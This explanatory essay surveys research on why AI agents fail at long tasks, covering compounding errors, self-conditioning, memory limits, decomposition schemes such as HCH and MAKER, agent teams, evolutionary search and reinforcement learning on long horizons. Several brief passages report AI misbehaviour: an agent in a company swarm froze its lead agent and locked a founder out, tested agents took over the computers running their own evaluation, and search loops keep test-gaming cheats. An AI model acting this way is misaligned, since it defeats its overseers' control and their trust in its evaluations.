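An agent can fail a long task because it chose a bad plan, lacked some knowledge, or made a mistake in carrying out a good plan. Sinha and colleagues isolated the third cause by giving models the plan and the knowledge they needed. The prompt lists common five-letter words, each paired with a whole number from −99 to 99. In each turn, the model receives a word, looks up its number and adds it to a running total. The words it receives are the plan, and the list is the knowledge.

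In one experiment, Qwen3 and Gemma3 models with 4 to 32 billion parameters kept a running total without reasoning in writing. All but the two smallest were nearly perfect on the first step, but even the best model, Qwen3-32B, had less than a 50% chance of getting every total right through turn 15. At a constant 99% accuracy per turn, that chance would not have dropped below 50% until turn 69. Larger models lasted considerably longer than small ones, although the task needed no extra knowledge and the smaller models could already do a single step.

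When models only had to look up a number or only had to add two numbers, they remained almost perfectly accurate over many turns. When they were given the numbers and only had to keep a running total, accuracy declined slowly. It fell faster when they also had to look up the numbers. Most of the difficulty therefore came from keeping track of a changing result while doing something else.

### Mistakes that lead to more mistakes

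Accuracy on individual turns also fell as the task went on, whereas the *p*^*n* model assumes it stays constant. The growing amount of text or the mistakes in it could have caused the decline. To separate these effects, Sinha and colleagues rewrote the record of earlier turns so that a chosen share of the language model's past answers was wrong, then measured accuracy at turn 100.

Even when a model's earlier answers were all correct, its accuracy on later turns was lower than on the first, so length alone did some harm. Accuracy fell further as the history included more wrong answers, an effect called *self-conditioning*. A likely cause is that pretraining teaches a model to continue a text in keeping with what came before, and a text full of wrong answers will probably contain more of them.

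Increasing model size fixed only the first problem. Models with more than 200 billion parameters, including Kimi K2 and DeepSeek-V3, were almost perfect at turn 100 when the record of their earlier answers was correct, but still got worse as it filled with mistakes. Qwen3 models trained with reinforcement learning to reason before answering kept a stable accuracy even when every earlier answer was wrong. The software deleted their reasoning from previous turns, and their new reasoning did not refer back to earlier answers. Prompting Gemma3 models to write a chain of thought did not remove the effect of earlier mistakes.

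Reasoning also let models do much more in one turn. GPT-5 could add 2,176 numbers with at least 80% accuracy, followed by Claude 4 Sonnet with 432, Grok 4 with 384 and Gemini 2.5 Pro with 120. Without reasoning, even the largest models tested could not reliably add more than six. Under the *p*^*n* formula, GPT-5's result corresponds to about 99.99% accuracy per addition. A model could in principle add a list in parallel, so the experimenters also had models multiply two-by-two matrices, which is thought to be a more serial task. The largest models failed to multiply even two matrices without written reasoning.

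Attempts to make models correct themselves worked less well. Prompting Gemma3 models to recheck the previous total before continuing helped at first, but the extra writing filled their context windows sooner. The Qwen3 reasoning models barely improved and sometimes made arithmetic mistakes while checking. Deleting all but the most recent turns helped, but only because the latest total contains everything needed to continue. In the two-week study, deleting the turns from day 3 would remove the agent's record of why it was running the experiment.

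To see whether self-conditioning occurs in more realistic work, the researchers read records of failed runs on three agent benchmarks and looked for agents that repeated or built on their own mistakes. They judged that this happened in about 20% of the failures on GAIA (general assistant tasks), 33% on WebShop (online shopping) and 48% on ALFWorld (simulated household tasks). These judgments are subjective, and an agent can also repeat a mistake because it can't find a better approach.

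### Computing MD5 by hand

MD5 is a standard procedure that turns a text into a 32-character code. It is a demanding test of serial work because a mistake at any step almost always produces a completely different code. In *Long-Horizon State Tracking in LLMs*, Pai and Xian (2026) had an agent carry out MD5 through 196 tool calls. In each of 64 rounds, the agent makes three calls and updates four large numbers that it needs in the next round. Four more calls begin and end the procedure. The tools do the arithmetic, but the agent must make the calls in order and copy the numbers correctly.

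The experimenters used gpt-oss-120b, an openly available model that uses about 5.5 billion of its 117 billion parameters for each token. Through one hosting provider, 34 sessions produced a code, and 21 of those codes (62%) were right. At 99% accuracy per call, the *p*^*n* formula gives a success rate of only 14%. Reaching 62% would require about 99.75% accuracy per call. But another 71 sessions produced no code because the agent looped or stopped early, or because the experimenters abandoned the run during development. Counting those as failures lowers the success rate to 20%, which would require about 99.2% accuracy per call.

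Success depended mainly on whether the software kept the model's earlier reasoning between turns. When the software removed it, the agent usually failed within 12 to 24 calls. Putting the same text in the model's visible messages instead of its reasoning channel didn't help. Some providers' software accepts earlier reasoning in the reasoning channel and some rejects it, so the same model can succeed with one provider and fail with another.

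This seems to conflict with the adding experiment, where reasoning models still performed well after losing their earlier reasoning. The tasks may explain the difference, since each turn of the adding experiment included the next instruction, while the MD5 agent had to remember where it was in the procedure. The models had also learned to use their reasoning in different ways.

Pai and Xian also replaced the calculating tools with a second copy of the model, which attempted each calculation three times and returned the most common answer. Voting removed most of the arithmetic mistakes, and the two copies could compute the code without an exact calculator. Most of the remaining failures happened because the first copy lost track of the numbers or the order of the calls, and correcting all the arithmetic did not fix those runs.

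The agent also made the same mistake in different runs. Seven of the longer runs skipped from round 39 to round 48, and all seven failed. Independent mistakes would rarely fall in exactly the same place, so a second attempt may repeat the first one's mistake.

### Noticing and repairing mistakes

In the *p*^*n* model, one mistake fails the whole task, but people make many mistakes in a two-week study and still finish it. Suppose a language model makes a mistake on 1% of its steps and immediately repairs 90% of them. Only 0.1% of steps then leave a lasting mistake, so the model has a 50% chance of finishing 693 steps, compared with 69 if it repaired none. Repairing 99% of mistakes would extend this to about 6,900 steps, even if the model still made mistakes on 1% of its steps.

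The later a model notices a mistake, the more work it has to redo, so it may run out of time even if it would eventually repair every mistake. If the model makes a mistake about once every 100 steps and notices each one ten steps later, redoing the spoiled work adds about 10% to the length of the task. If it notices each one after 100 steps, the total work roughly doubles, and after 1,000 steps it grows elevenfold.

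The MD5 experiment suggests that models notice mistakes more easily when the result looks wrong. In the version without exact tools, the model often subtracted the wrong multiple of a large number but caught the mistake because the result was the wrong size. When the agent with tools put the four numbers in the wrong order, both the inputs and the results still looked ordinary, and in the failed runs the calculation stayed wrong from that point on.

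A crash in the training code on day 4 of the two-week study is easy to notice, like the result of the wrong size, because an error message appears almost at once. A subtle bug is harder to notice. Suppose the script that removes duplicate documents also removes many short arithmetic exercises because they look alike. All twelve training runs finish normally, and the models trained on the filtered text do worse at arithmetic. The researcher could easily conclude that removing duplicates harms arithmetic, and may discover the bug only when the results of the second experiment make no sense.

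A wrong premise can be even harder to notice because every later step may be correct. If the arithmetic test mostly contains sums that appear word for word in the training text, it measures memory instead of arithmetic, and even an agent that is 99.99% accurate at each later step would very likely reach the wrong conclusion. Checking the code, repeating the runs and recalculating the averages would all confirm the result. To find the error, the researcher would have to question the choice of test, and nothing after day 3 gives them a reason to do so.

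Models seem to have become better at repairing mistakes. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* attributes the growth in time horizons mainly to greater reliability and ability to adapt to mistakes, along with better reasoning and tool use. METR's staff compared 31 failed runs by a 2023 version of GPT-4 with runs by a newer model, which more often changed its approach instead of repeating a failed action. Agents still struggled when they got no clear feedback or had to look for information they needed, as would happen with a subtle bug or a wrong premise.

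This evidence is qualitative, and measured recovery rates are scarce. The adding experiment comes close to measuring recovery, but it tests whether a model updates its previous total correctly, even if that total was already wrong. A high score shows that old mistakes don't cause new ones, not that the model repairs the old ones. OpenAI's success rates don't isolate recovery either, since an agent may succeed by repairing a mistake or by never making one. Researchers could measure recovery directly by planting a known mistake partway through a task and recording how often agents repair it and after how many steps. Zhao suggests planting mistakes in tasks that agents attempt repeatedly at several lengths, which would also help separate poor recovery from self-conditioning and differences in difficulty.

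## Memory, sub-tasks and teams of agents

An agent can repair an early mistake only if it still has some record of what it did, and that record grows quickly. If an agent makes 1,000 tool calls during the two-week study, and each adds about 2,000 tokens of commands, code and output, the record reaches two million tokens. A context window of one million tokens would be full about halfway through. From then on, the agent has to work without most of its own history in view, or someone has to divide the work so that no single model call needs the whole history.

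### When the record no longer fits

In the most common remedy, the scaffold prompts the model for a summary when the context window is nearly full, clears the window and restarts from the summary. The model has to choose what to keep before it is clear what will matter. The threshold for treating two documents as duplicates looks like a minor setting on day 4, but it may explain why the arithmetic scores have fallen by day 7. Losses also accumulate, because the model writes each summary from the one before. If each summary has a 95% chance of keeping a given detail, the detail has only about a 60% chance of surviving ten of them.

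An agent can also keep notes in files, which stay outside the context window until it opens them. The notes don't disappear, but the agent has to write down the right details and later think to look for them. An old note, such as one saying that a filter works, can also mislead it for days. In September 2025, Anthropic reported that file-based notes, combined with clearing old tool output from the window, improved Claude's performance on an internal search test by 39%. Clearing old output alone gave a 29% improvement, so most of the gain came from removing text.

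With retrieval, software stores the full record and searches it for passages that resemble the current question. This fails when the relevant passage doesn't resemble the question. For example, "Why did arithmetic get worse?" shares almost no words with a line of code that sets a similarity threshold to 0.8, even if that line is the cause.

*Recursive Language Models* (2025), by Zhang, Kraska and Khattab, describes a method that keeps a long text out of the model's context window. A Python session holds the text as a variable, and the model writes code to search it or cut it into pieces. The code can call another model on each piece and store the answers as further variables. In one test, the model had to find all the pairs of entries in a list that met certain conditions. GPT-5 scored below 0.1% on its own and 58% with the recursive method, even though the list would have fitted easily in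 its window. On questions that required searching a thousand documents, the recursive method scored 91%, compared with 70% for an agent that summarised as it read. However, the model must choose how to cut up a text it hasn't read, and it can miss a connection between two pieces that never appear in the same call.

Even a perfect summary may not be enough to keep a model reliable on a long task. In *LEAD*, Pushkin and Abbé (2026) tested models on puzzles in which the current position contains everything needed to continue. In one condition, the model made as many moves as it could, reported the position and started again from there with an empty context window. In another, the model made only one move per call. Single-move calls were generally more reliable, although the restarts lost no information. GPT-5.2 was an exception on the larger puzzles, where restarting worked better.

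### Learning a field during the project

People learn from a project as well as keeping a record of it. Someone who enters an unfamiliar field is confused for days or weeks, but gradually forms new concepts and often new words for them. Steps that once took an hour of careful thought become obvious. But a deployed model's weights stay fixed throughout a project, so it starts each new context window with the same abilities as the last. Even on day 10, the agent has to start each window by reading the project notes, much as a capable newcomer would.

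The *continual-learning objection* to the idea that today's models could carry out long research is that they lack basic learning abilities, which makes them less productive. The podcaster Dwarkesh Patel (2026) says in *Responding to objections to recursive self-improvement* that he has argued this for a year and a half. He thinks GPT-6 can solve some of the most famous open problems in mathematics but can't do his video editor's job. He suggests measuring how quickly an AI masters a video game it has never seen, which humans do very fast. He still expects superintelligence by 2030, because he thinks progress in AI research is easy enough to measure that models can improve their successors without first having these abilities.

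Developers could in principle keep training a model while it works. One obstacle is *catastrophic forgetting*, in which training on new material damages what a network learned earlier. *Rich Sutton and Khurram Javed*, a page by the investor Sequoia Capital about a podcast with the two researchers, reports that they consider forgetting "totally curable". Sutton is a pioneer of reinforcement learning, and he and Javed have founded a company to build agents that learn continuously. They argue that an agent's approximations of the world need constant updating because the world is far more complex than any agent or simulator. Their proposed cure, continual backprop, repeatedly resets a small share of a network's least useful units so that the network can keep learning. The published demonstrations used networks far smaller than a leading language model.

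A proposed test would separate learning from recall. A developer removes everything about a conceptually deep subject, such as general relativity, from a model's training data, but can otherwise make the model as large and well trained as possible. The model then gets one textbook on the subject, which it can use in any way, and has to do research tasks that require the book's ideas at the level of a competent graduate assistant. Those who share the objection predict that the model could look up methods and carry out calculations, but could not help find the right conceptual set-up, which is the difficult part of research on relativity.

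The reply is that long contexts, notes and frequent retraining may be enough. A 600-page textbook at 500 tokens a page is 300,000 tokens, which fits in a context window of a million tokens. The model could work through every exercise, write its own guide to the subject and keep all of this in its context. A person can't hold a whole textbook in mind, which is partly why people have to learn a subject more deeply before they can use it.

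Retraining works on a slower cycle. Models can write down small discoveries as fast as they produce tokens, and developers can include those discoveries in the next model's training data. If a new concept is a long series of small discoveries, each built on the last, this process could eventually produce new concepts. It would be slower than a person's learning but would have no fixed limit. It is doubtful whether a few thousand pages of notes from one project would change the next model's abilities much, since models usually need far more examples than people do.

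How much the objection matters therefore depends on the project's length. A two-week study produces few enough results that good notes could plausibly hold them all. A three-year project could benefit from nine new models if the developer retrains every four months. A three-month project in a new field may be the worst case, because its record is too long for one context window and it ends before the developer retrains the model.

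The textbook test hasn't settled the matter because it is very expensive. General relativity appears throughout ordinary text, so commercial models are unsuitable, and excluding it means pretraining a large model from scratch. A cheaper version could use a field that emerged after a model's training data ended. Success would be strong evidence against the objection, but failure would be harder to interpret because the same model might have done more with a better scaffold.

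### A person who can consult copies of themselves

If one worker can't hold a whole project in mind, many workers might each take a small part. Paul Christiano, an alignment researcher, described an extreme version in 2016. In it, a person called Hugh has to answer a question and can put further questions to a machine. The machine answers exactly as Hugh would if he had the same machine. Christiano called this *HCH*, short for "Humans Consulting HCH", a name that refers to itself as the definition does.

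Suppose Hugh has an hour to explain why removing duplicates made a model worse at arithmetic. He asks the machine what share of the deleted documents contained sums. The copy of Hugh who receives this question can't read all the documents in an hour, so he divides them among further copies and adds up their counts. Hugh learns that many of the deleted documents were arithmetic exercises, and uses this to choose his next question. If every copy works for one hour and asks ten questions, a tree with four levels contains 1,111 hours of thought, more than half a working year. A tree with six levels contains 111,111 hours, or about 55 working years.

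The tree could outperform Hugh even if no one in it is more able than he is. It can read more than he could in a lifetime, and it can have fresh copies check each step of an argument without knowing which answer the others expect. Its advantage in speed on serial work is much smaller. In Ngo's terms, a large HCH tree resembles a (*t*,*n*)-AGI with an enormous *n*, and it would be far more than slightly superhuman on any task that divides well into sub-tasks.

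*Factored cognition* is the hypothesis that difficult thinking can be divided into small pieces that people can do with little knowledge of the whole. Ought, a non-profit research organisation, studied it with human participants.

### Training a model to imitate the tree

No one can build a tree of human copies, but a model could learn to imitate one. *Supervising strong learners by amplifying weak experts* (Christiano, Shlegeris and Amodei, 2018) calls the procedure *iterated amplification*:

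1. A person answers questions with the help of a weak model, splitting each question into parts that the model can handle.
2. Developers train a new model to give the same final answers in a single call.
3. The person answers harder questions with the help of the new model, and the cycle repeats.

If the person consults the model ten times per question, the first new model imitates a person with ten helpers. The next model imitates a person whose ten helpers each had ten helpers. After six rounds, one call to the model imitates a tree of helpers with a million at the bottom. AlphaZero improved at Go through a similar cycle. A search through possible moves found better moves than the network's first guess, and the network then learned to predict the search's result.

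The 2018 experiments replaced the person with a simple program and used algorithmic tasks, such as applying a permutation many times. To apply it 64 times, the program has the model apply it 32 times and then 32 more. The model learned such tasks without being given the correct answers to the hard versions. But the experimenters already knew how to split each task, which is the difficult part in research.

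Errors can also grow from round to round. If a person relies on ten answers and each is wrong 1% of the time, nearly 10% of the combined answers depend on at least one mistake. A model that learns from those answers will pass the mistakes on to the next round, so the person needs spare calls to the model to check answers, and the checks must catch mistakes faster than the tree of sub-tasks adds them.

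### Insights that may not split

The main objection to factored cognition is that some insights come only to someone who has worked on a problem for a long time. If a concept takes 300 hours to learn, no copy of Hugh with a one-hour limit can learn it, and a note from an earlier copy doesn't help if it takes 300 hours to understand. A big enough tree of copies could still find the insight by trying everything, but this is impractical because even a thousand-word vocabulary allows 10^30 ten-word sentences.

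Science gives some support to the opposite view, since a student can learn calculus in a year without rediscovering it. But the student still needs that year, which suggests that decomposition works when each worker has enough time to absorb the concepts their part requires. Language models have an advantage over Hugh here because they begin with concepts from nearly every field, and a context window of a million tokens holds about 180 papers of average length. The objection is strongest for concepts that nobody has written down yet, which makes it similar to the objection about continual learning.

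Someone also has to find the right way to split the problem. In the two-week study, the researcher has to invent the stages. Newer models get further in long computer games, but a game is already divided into stages, and its saved position keeps a player from drifting far off course.

Christiano's recent statements do little to settle this dispute. He gave three public lectures in November 2026, published as *One of AI’s most careful thinkers finally sounds the alarm*, and an interview, published in Patel's *Paul Christiano* (2026). The summaries of both concern the risk that AI systems will seize power, and neither mentions HCH or amplification. In *On Dwarkesh Patel’s November 2026 Podcast With Paul Christiano* (2026), Zvi Mowshowitz remarks that the world Christiano describes is close to the one he might have described in 2016, apart from its timing.

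The lectures do bear on the purpose of amplification, which was to let people supervise models more capable than themselves. BetaKit's *AI development unlikely to slow anytime soon, OpenAI Foundation board member says* (2026) reports that Christiano expects large parts of AI development to become extremely hard for humans to follow, so that people will have to rely on AI to measure and review other AI. But according to Patel's summary, Christiano gives no single current approach, presumably including amplification, better than even odds of keeping superintelligence under control. On continual learning, he argues that superintelligence will be good at learning from real-world experience, and that humans might be unable to compete even with a system trained entirely inside a data centre. Both are predictions about future systems, not claims about deployed models.

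### A million moves without a mistake

The most extreme working example of decomposition is MAKER, from *Solving a Million-Step LLM Task with Zero Errors* (2025) by Meyerson and colleagues. The task was the Tower of Hanoi, a puzzle in which a player moves a stack of disks between three pegs, one disk at a time, without placing a larger disk on a smaller one. The shortest solution for *n* disks takes 2^*n* − 1 moves, so the paper's 20-disk version required 1,048,575. Each move went to a separate model call, which received the strategy and the current position and returned one move and the new position.

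MAKER discards answers that are suspiciously long or badly formatted, and takes a vote among the rest. It keeps asking until one answer is *k* votes ahead of every other. If a model is right with probability *p* and all its wrong answers are the same, the right answer wins with probability

1 / (1 + ((1 − *p*)/*p*)^*k*)

Suppose *p* is 99.8%. A model working alone would make about 2,100 mistakes over the whole puzzle.

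| Lead required (*k*) | Wrong moves after voting | Chance of a perfect solution |
|---|---|---|
| 1 (no vote) | 1 in 500 | Practically zero |
| 2 | 1 in 250,000 | 1.5% |
| 3 | 1 in 124 million | 99.2% |
| 4 | 1 in 62 billion | 99.998% |

Each extra vote makes an error about 500 times rarer, so the number of votes per move only has to grow with the logarithm of the number of moves. The votes on each move can run in parallel, but the moves have to happen in order. MAKER used a lead of three votes and finished without an error. In the *p*^*n* model, voting raised *p* enough for a run of a million steps to succeed.

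The result depends on the puzzle having a well-known strategy, a position that fits in a few lines, and moves of roughly equal difficulty. Research has none of these features. LEAD shows what can happen when a task has the first two but some steps are much harder than others.

### Where the errors cluster

Pushkin and Abbé compared the Tower of Hanoi with Checkers Jumping, in which *n* red and *n* blue pieces in a row must swap places by sliding and jumping. The solution takes (*n* + 1)² − 1 moves, or 195 when *n* is 13. The prompt again gave the strategy. On the Tower of Hanoi with up to 12 disks, OpenAI's o4-mini got each move wrong at most 8% of the time. On Checkers Jumping, it got most moves right almost every time but got a few wrong more than half the time.

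Voting makes errors on those few moves more likely. If a model is right 40% of the time and otherwise always makes the same mistake, the right answer wins only 23% of the time when the winner needs a three-vote lead, and less than 2% of the time when it needs a ten-vote lead. A single move like this limits the success rate of the whole solution, however reliable the others are. Each call sees only the position that the previous call reported, so nothing later can reveal the mistake.

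On the hard moves, the models usually chose a legal and correct move but wrote out the new position wrongly. In a long block of identical pieces, o4-mini tended to drop one, while GPT-5.2 tended to add one. Transformers are known to have trouble copying long runs of the same symbol. The disks in the Tower of Hanoi each have their own number, which makes the position much easier to copy. Pushkin and Abbé suspect that numbering the checkers would help, but they didn't test it. Different models had trouble with largely different moves, so voting among different models might correct mistakes that copies of one model all share.

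The paper's own method, also called LEAD, gives the model more context at difficult moves. For each move, it first collects several independent answers and accepts the move if they all agree. Otherwise, it asks the model for the next eight moves, starting both from the current position and from the one before. It discards any sequence that contradicts the moves already made, then counts each remaining sequence as a vote for the current move until one answer leads by three votes.

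A model can do better on a hard move if it starts earlier in the puzzle, even though the current position contains all the information it needs. On the hardest move of a 15-piece puzzle, GPT-5.2 was right 50% of the time when it started at that move, 74% when it started one move earlier, and 100% when it started two moves earlier. This is a small piece of evidence that some steps are easier for a worker who has followed the problem than for one who is only given a complete description of it.

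| Pieces of each colour | Moves | One call per move | With voting | LEAD |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 11 | 143 | 14% | 76% | 100% |
| 12 | 168 | 0% | 16% | 56% |

These are o4-mini's success rates over 50 runs. With 13 pieces of each colour, LEAD succeeded 76% of the time, more often than with 12, although the solution is longer. The difference could be chance, or success could depend less on the number of moves than on which hard moves come up. When Pushkin and Abbé stopped LEAD from combining sequences from different starting points, its success rate with 13 pieces fell to zero.

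The extra reliability takes many more tokens. With 13 pieces, o4-mini used about 460,000 tokens per solution with one call per move, 1.5 million with voting and 7 million with LEAD. LEAD still relies on disagreement between answers to find the hard moves. On the largest puzzles, the first set of answers often agreed on a wrong move, and the experimenters had to increase the set to 70 answers to prevent this. To study execution on its own, they barred the models from using tools. Earlier work cited in the paper found that such models can write a short program that prints the whole solution, so an ordinary agent would have no reason to use these methods. The equivalent in research is to give every routine step to a program and use model calls for the steps that no program can do.

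### Teams of research agents

In most agent teams, a lead agent splits a request into parts, sends them to sub-agents with their own context windows, and combines their reports. *How we built our multi-agent research system* (Anthropic, 2025) describes a team led by Claude Opus 4, with the smaller Sonnet 4 as sub-agents, that scored 90% higher than Opus 4 alone on Anthropic's internal test of research questions. These questions required searching for information, which is easy to split into parts. The team used about 15 times as many tokens as an ordinary chat, compared with about four times for a single agent, so some of the advantage came from using more tokens. Early versions started dozens of sub-agents for simple questions, or had several repeat the same search because the lead agent's instructions were vague.

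*Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems* (Kim and colleagues, 2025) compared single agents with several kinds of team across 180 configurations. A team with a central coordinator did 81% better than a single agent on financial analysis, where sub-agents could examine different questions separately. On a planning task in which each action changed what was possible next, every kind of team did worse than a single agent, by 39% to 70%. Amdahl's law explains only the lack of benefit. The teams did worse because the agents spent part of a limited budget on messages to coordinate, and each handover left out something the next agent needed.

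Coordination gets harder as a team grows. Ten agents that all talk to one another have 45 pairs to keep consistent, and a hundred have 4,950. A lead agent reduces this to one connection per sub-agent, but the team then depends on the lead, which can fail in ways that human managers rarely do. In one second-hand account, which Zvi Mowshowitz relays from a company's co-founder, another founder asked about reproducing an old security vulnerability, and content filters stopped the lead agent of the company's internal swarm. Another agent took over, froze the lead agent and locked the founder out of his main interface to the swarm.

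In the two-week study, a team of agents could help with the reading, and on day 7 separate agents could each look for a different fault in the results. The rest of the time, one agent with a good record of its own decisions would probably do better than a team.

### Propose, test, keep the best

Another way to organise many model calls is to score their results and build on those that score well. AlphaEvolve, which Google DeepMind announced in May 2025, starts from a working program and an automatic test that can score any program. In each round, the system puts promising programs from a database into a prompt, and a Gemini model proposes changes. Software runs and scores the changed programs, then adds the good ones to the database for the next round. The database also keeps some variety so that the search doesn't get stuck on a single line of improvement.

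Such a loop can be deeply serial, since a change in round 500 may build on hundreds of earlier ones. No model call needs a record of those changes, because the current program already contains everything that worked. Bad proposals do little harm, because the loop discards any that fail the test. Google reported that AlphaEvolve found a scheduling rule that recovers on average 0.7% of Google's worldwide computing resources, and sped up an important part of Gemini's training code by 23%. AlphaEvolve also found new mathematical constructions.

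The search depends on its test, which must be quick, automatic and hard to fool. The time each test takes limits how many successive rounds the search can run. In two weeks, a loop with a ten-second test can run about 120,000 rounds. If each test requires training a small model for six hours, the loop can run only 56, however many machines are available.

Noise can also make a useless change look like an improvement. Suppose the loop tries 1,000 changes to a training method, none of which makes any difference, and the random variation in a score has a standard deviation of half a percentage point. The change with the best score will look about 1.6 points better than the original. The loop will keep that change and build on it unless someone repeats the test with fresh training runs.

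The search will also keep anything that raises the score by cheating, such as a program that recognises the test cases. Capable agents may go further. The introduction to Christiano's lectures describes how agents that OpenAI was testing took over the computers running their own evaluation. The safest tests for an AlphaEvolve-style loop check the result itself, for example by multiplying out a proposed formula to confirm that it is correct.

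In the study of duplicate documents, a loop like this could find a faster training script or a filter that raises arithmetic scores. But if a model can score well on the test by memorising sums, the loop may select a filter that keeps those sums in the training data.

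## Training on long tasks by reinforcement learning

AlphaEvolve improves a program but does not change the model that proposes the edits. Reinforcement learning uses a similar loop to improve the model itself, so what the model learns from one task can help with the next. Much of the recent progress in written reasoning and agent work came from this kind of training. It works best when attempts are short and a program can check them, but research usually requires long attempts that a program cannot check.

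### The training loop

In *reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards*, the reward comes from an automatic check. Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, describe it formally. The model reads a prompt *x* and writes an answer *y*, and a verifier returns a reward *r*, which is 1 if the answer is correct and 0 otherwise. Training adjusts the model's weights to raise the expected value of *r* over the training prompts and the model's own answers. One round might go as follows:

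1. The model attempts the same task eight times.
2. A program checks each attempt, for example by running tests on the code.
3. The training software subtracts the group's average reward from each reward. If two of the eight attempts succeed, the average is 0.25, so each success scores +0.75 and each failure −0.25.
4. The software changes the weights so that the tokens in the successful attempts become more likely and those in the failed attempts less likely.

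GRPO (group relative policy optimisation), a common training method, scores each attempt at a task by comparing it with the other attempts in its group. Training changes the model based on these scores, and the next round starts with the changed model. If all the attempts in a group of eight fail, or all succeed, every score is zero and the model learns nothing from the task. Developers therefore need tasks that the model completes only some of the time.

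### AlphaZero and the human range

Nothing in the loop limits the model to human performance, because what it learns from depends only on the check. DeepMind's AlphaZero (2017) is the best-known example of a system surpassing humans this way. It started with only the rules of Go, chess and shogi and played at random, but within days of learning from its own searches it played better than any human. Toby Ord observes in *The Extreme Inefficiency of RL for Frontier Models* (Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative, 2025) that DeepMind's Go and Atari agents passed through the human range with no visible slowdown in learning.

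Go has several features that research lacks. A computer can play out a game exactly and with little compute, and the rules determine who won. Self-play supplies an opponent of equal strength at every stage, so the program always wins about half its games and always has something to learn. The search also gave AlphaZero a better target at every move, which is far more feedback than one result per game. On day 3 of the two-week study, the agent has no search that can reliably identify the better hypothesis, and the result that might identify it is days away.

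*AIs being bad at AI research says nothing about acceleration* expects laboratories to apply reinforcement learning to the whole research process, from idea to code, experiment and result. It warns that the outcomes are sparse and arrive long after the idea. Parts of the work, such as finding bugs, repairing failed runs and noticing anomalies in data, are much easier to reward because developers can collect many clearly labelled examples. A model trained on these tasks would speed up a human researcher, but the training wouldn't directly teach it which experiment to run.

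### What length does to training

If an agent makes a thousand tool calls over the two-week study and its final result passes the check, GRPO gives every token in the attempt the same credit (*Beyond Timestamps*, 2026). *Credit assignment* is the problem of working out which actions deserved it. According to *Learning from Environmental Feedback* (2026), passing the final reward back to every step can reinforce useless actions in successful attempts and suppress useful ones in failed attempts. If an agent has an excellent hypothesis but introduces a fatal bug on day 9, it learns to avoid the hypothesis along with the bug.

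With enough attempts, these errors average out. Suppose half the attempts make a good choice at some step, and that choice raises the chance of success from 40% to 60%. After 100 attempts, the difference in success rates would be about twice its standard error, which is just enough to notice. If the choice raises the chance by only two percentage points, detecting the effect takes about 10,000 attempts. In a long task, most single actions probably have similarly small effects.

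But long tasks also allow fewer attempts. The table compares ten-minute tasks with 40-hour tasks (one work week) on a budget of 24 billion tokens. It assumes the success rates, a writing speed of 100 tokens a second, and token use that grows in proportion to the time a human would take.

| | Ten-minute tasks | One-week tasks |
|---|---|---|
| Tokens per attempt | 10,000 | 2.4 million |
| Attempts in the budget | 2.4 million | 10,000 |
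| Groups of eight attempts | 300,000 | 1,250 |
| Success rate | 50% | 1% |
| Groups with both successes and failures | About 298,000 | About 97 |
| Time for 1,000 rounds in sequence | 28 hours | 278 days |

The short tasks give about 3,000 times as many useful groups. Length accounts for a factor of 240, and the low success rate on the long tasks accounts for the rest. The last row shows a separate problem. Training is itself a serial task, because each round starts from the weights that the previous round produced. More processors allow more attempts per round, but they don't make a single attempt finish sooner. Developers can overlap rounds by learning from attempts that a slightly older version of the model began, though this works less well as the difference between the versions grows. The 278 days also exclude time the agent spends waiting for its experiments.

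### Effective horizon length

Cotra (2020), in *Forecasting TAI with biological anchors*, included the cost of length in a formula for the computation needed to train a transformative model, meaning roughly one that could speed up economic growth tenfold:

training computation = *F* × *H* × *K* × *P*^*α*

*F* is the number of operations the model performs per subjective second, which is one second of experience at a human pace. *P* is the number of parameters, and *K* × *P*^*α* is the number of data points needed to train the model. *H* is the *effective horizon length*, the amount of experience needed per data point to tell whether a small change to the model has made it better or worse. When a model learns to predict the next word, *H* is about a second. If it learns only from the outcome of week-long projects, *H* is a week, and the computation grows in proportion.

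To illustrate the formula, Cotra considers a model that could learn a new video game as quickly as a person. With *H* at one hour, *F* at 10^11, *P* at 3 billion, *K* at 1,700 and *α* at 0.8, training would take about 2 × 10^25 operations, roughly as many as GPT-4's. For a transformative model, with perhaps 300 trillion parameters, the estimates are far higher:

| Case | Median effective horizon | Median training operations |
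|---|---|---|
| Short | 32 seconds | 10^31 |
| Medium | 8.8 hours | 3 × 10^34 |
| Long | About a year | 10^38 |

We can compare the formula with what has happened since by applying it to a smaller model, with one trillion parameters and ten operations per parameter per subjective second. With a horizon of one second, the formula gives about 7 × 10^25 operations, within a factor of four of the estimate for GPT-4. With a horizon of 40 hours, it gives 10^31, which would take a million processors about 300 years at 10^15 operations a second each. Yet agents already complete some of METR's tasks of about that length, so they can't have learned to do so mainly from data points that each took a work week of experience.

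Cotra anticipated several ways this could happen. Skills learned on short tasks might carry over to long ones, as a model that has learned the rules of addition can add longer numbers than it has practised on. Long-range behaviour might also be simple enough to learn from a few long examples, which would keep the average example short. If one data point in 10,000 lasts 40 hours and the rest last a second, the average is about 15 seconds. OpenAI's bot for the video game Dota became a strong player with a horizon of about two minutes, although games last about 20 minutes, because its fast tactics made up for mediocre strategy.

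The argument for a long horizon concerned a different ability, learning new skills as efficiently as people do. Cotra thought a transformative model would need this ability, and that evolution had selected for it over generations lasting months or years. METR's tasks hardly test it, so models' success on longer tasks doesn't settle whether a long horizon is needed. *Revisiting the Horizon Length Hypothesis* finds the empirical evidence for the hypothesis inconclusive and notes that a task's horizon is hard to measure. The formula is more useful as a reason to avoid training directly on long tasks than as a way to predict dates.

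### Working up from short tasks

In *h1*, Motwani, Ivanova and colleagues (2025) directly tested transfer from short tasks to long ones. They chained school arithmetic problems so that the answer to each was used in the next, and rewarded a model with 3 billion parameters only for the final answer. They trained the model on single problems first, then on chains of two, and so on up to five. Its accuracy rose from 6.7% to 18.8% on chains of four, and from 3.6% to 9.8% on chains of five.

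Training only on single problems, only on chains of five, or on a random mixture brought no improvement on long chains. The run that used only chains of five failed because the model rarely received a reward. At 3.6% accuracy, a group of eight attempts contains a success only about a quarter of the time. In the staged version, each stage made the next one learnable. After training on chains of up to three, the model's accuracy on chains of four had risen to 15.6% before it trained on any of that length.

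Training on chains of problems also improved the model's ability to carry a result forward, a skill separate from arithmetic. Before training, the model solved 83% of single problems. If its errors had been independent, it would have solved 69% of chains of two, but it solved only 35%. The training also raised accuracy on harder mathematics tests, about doubling it in the best case.

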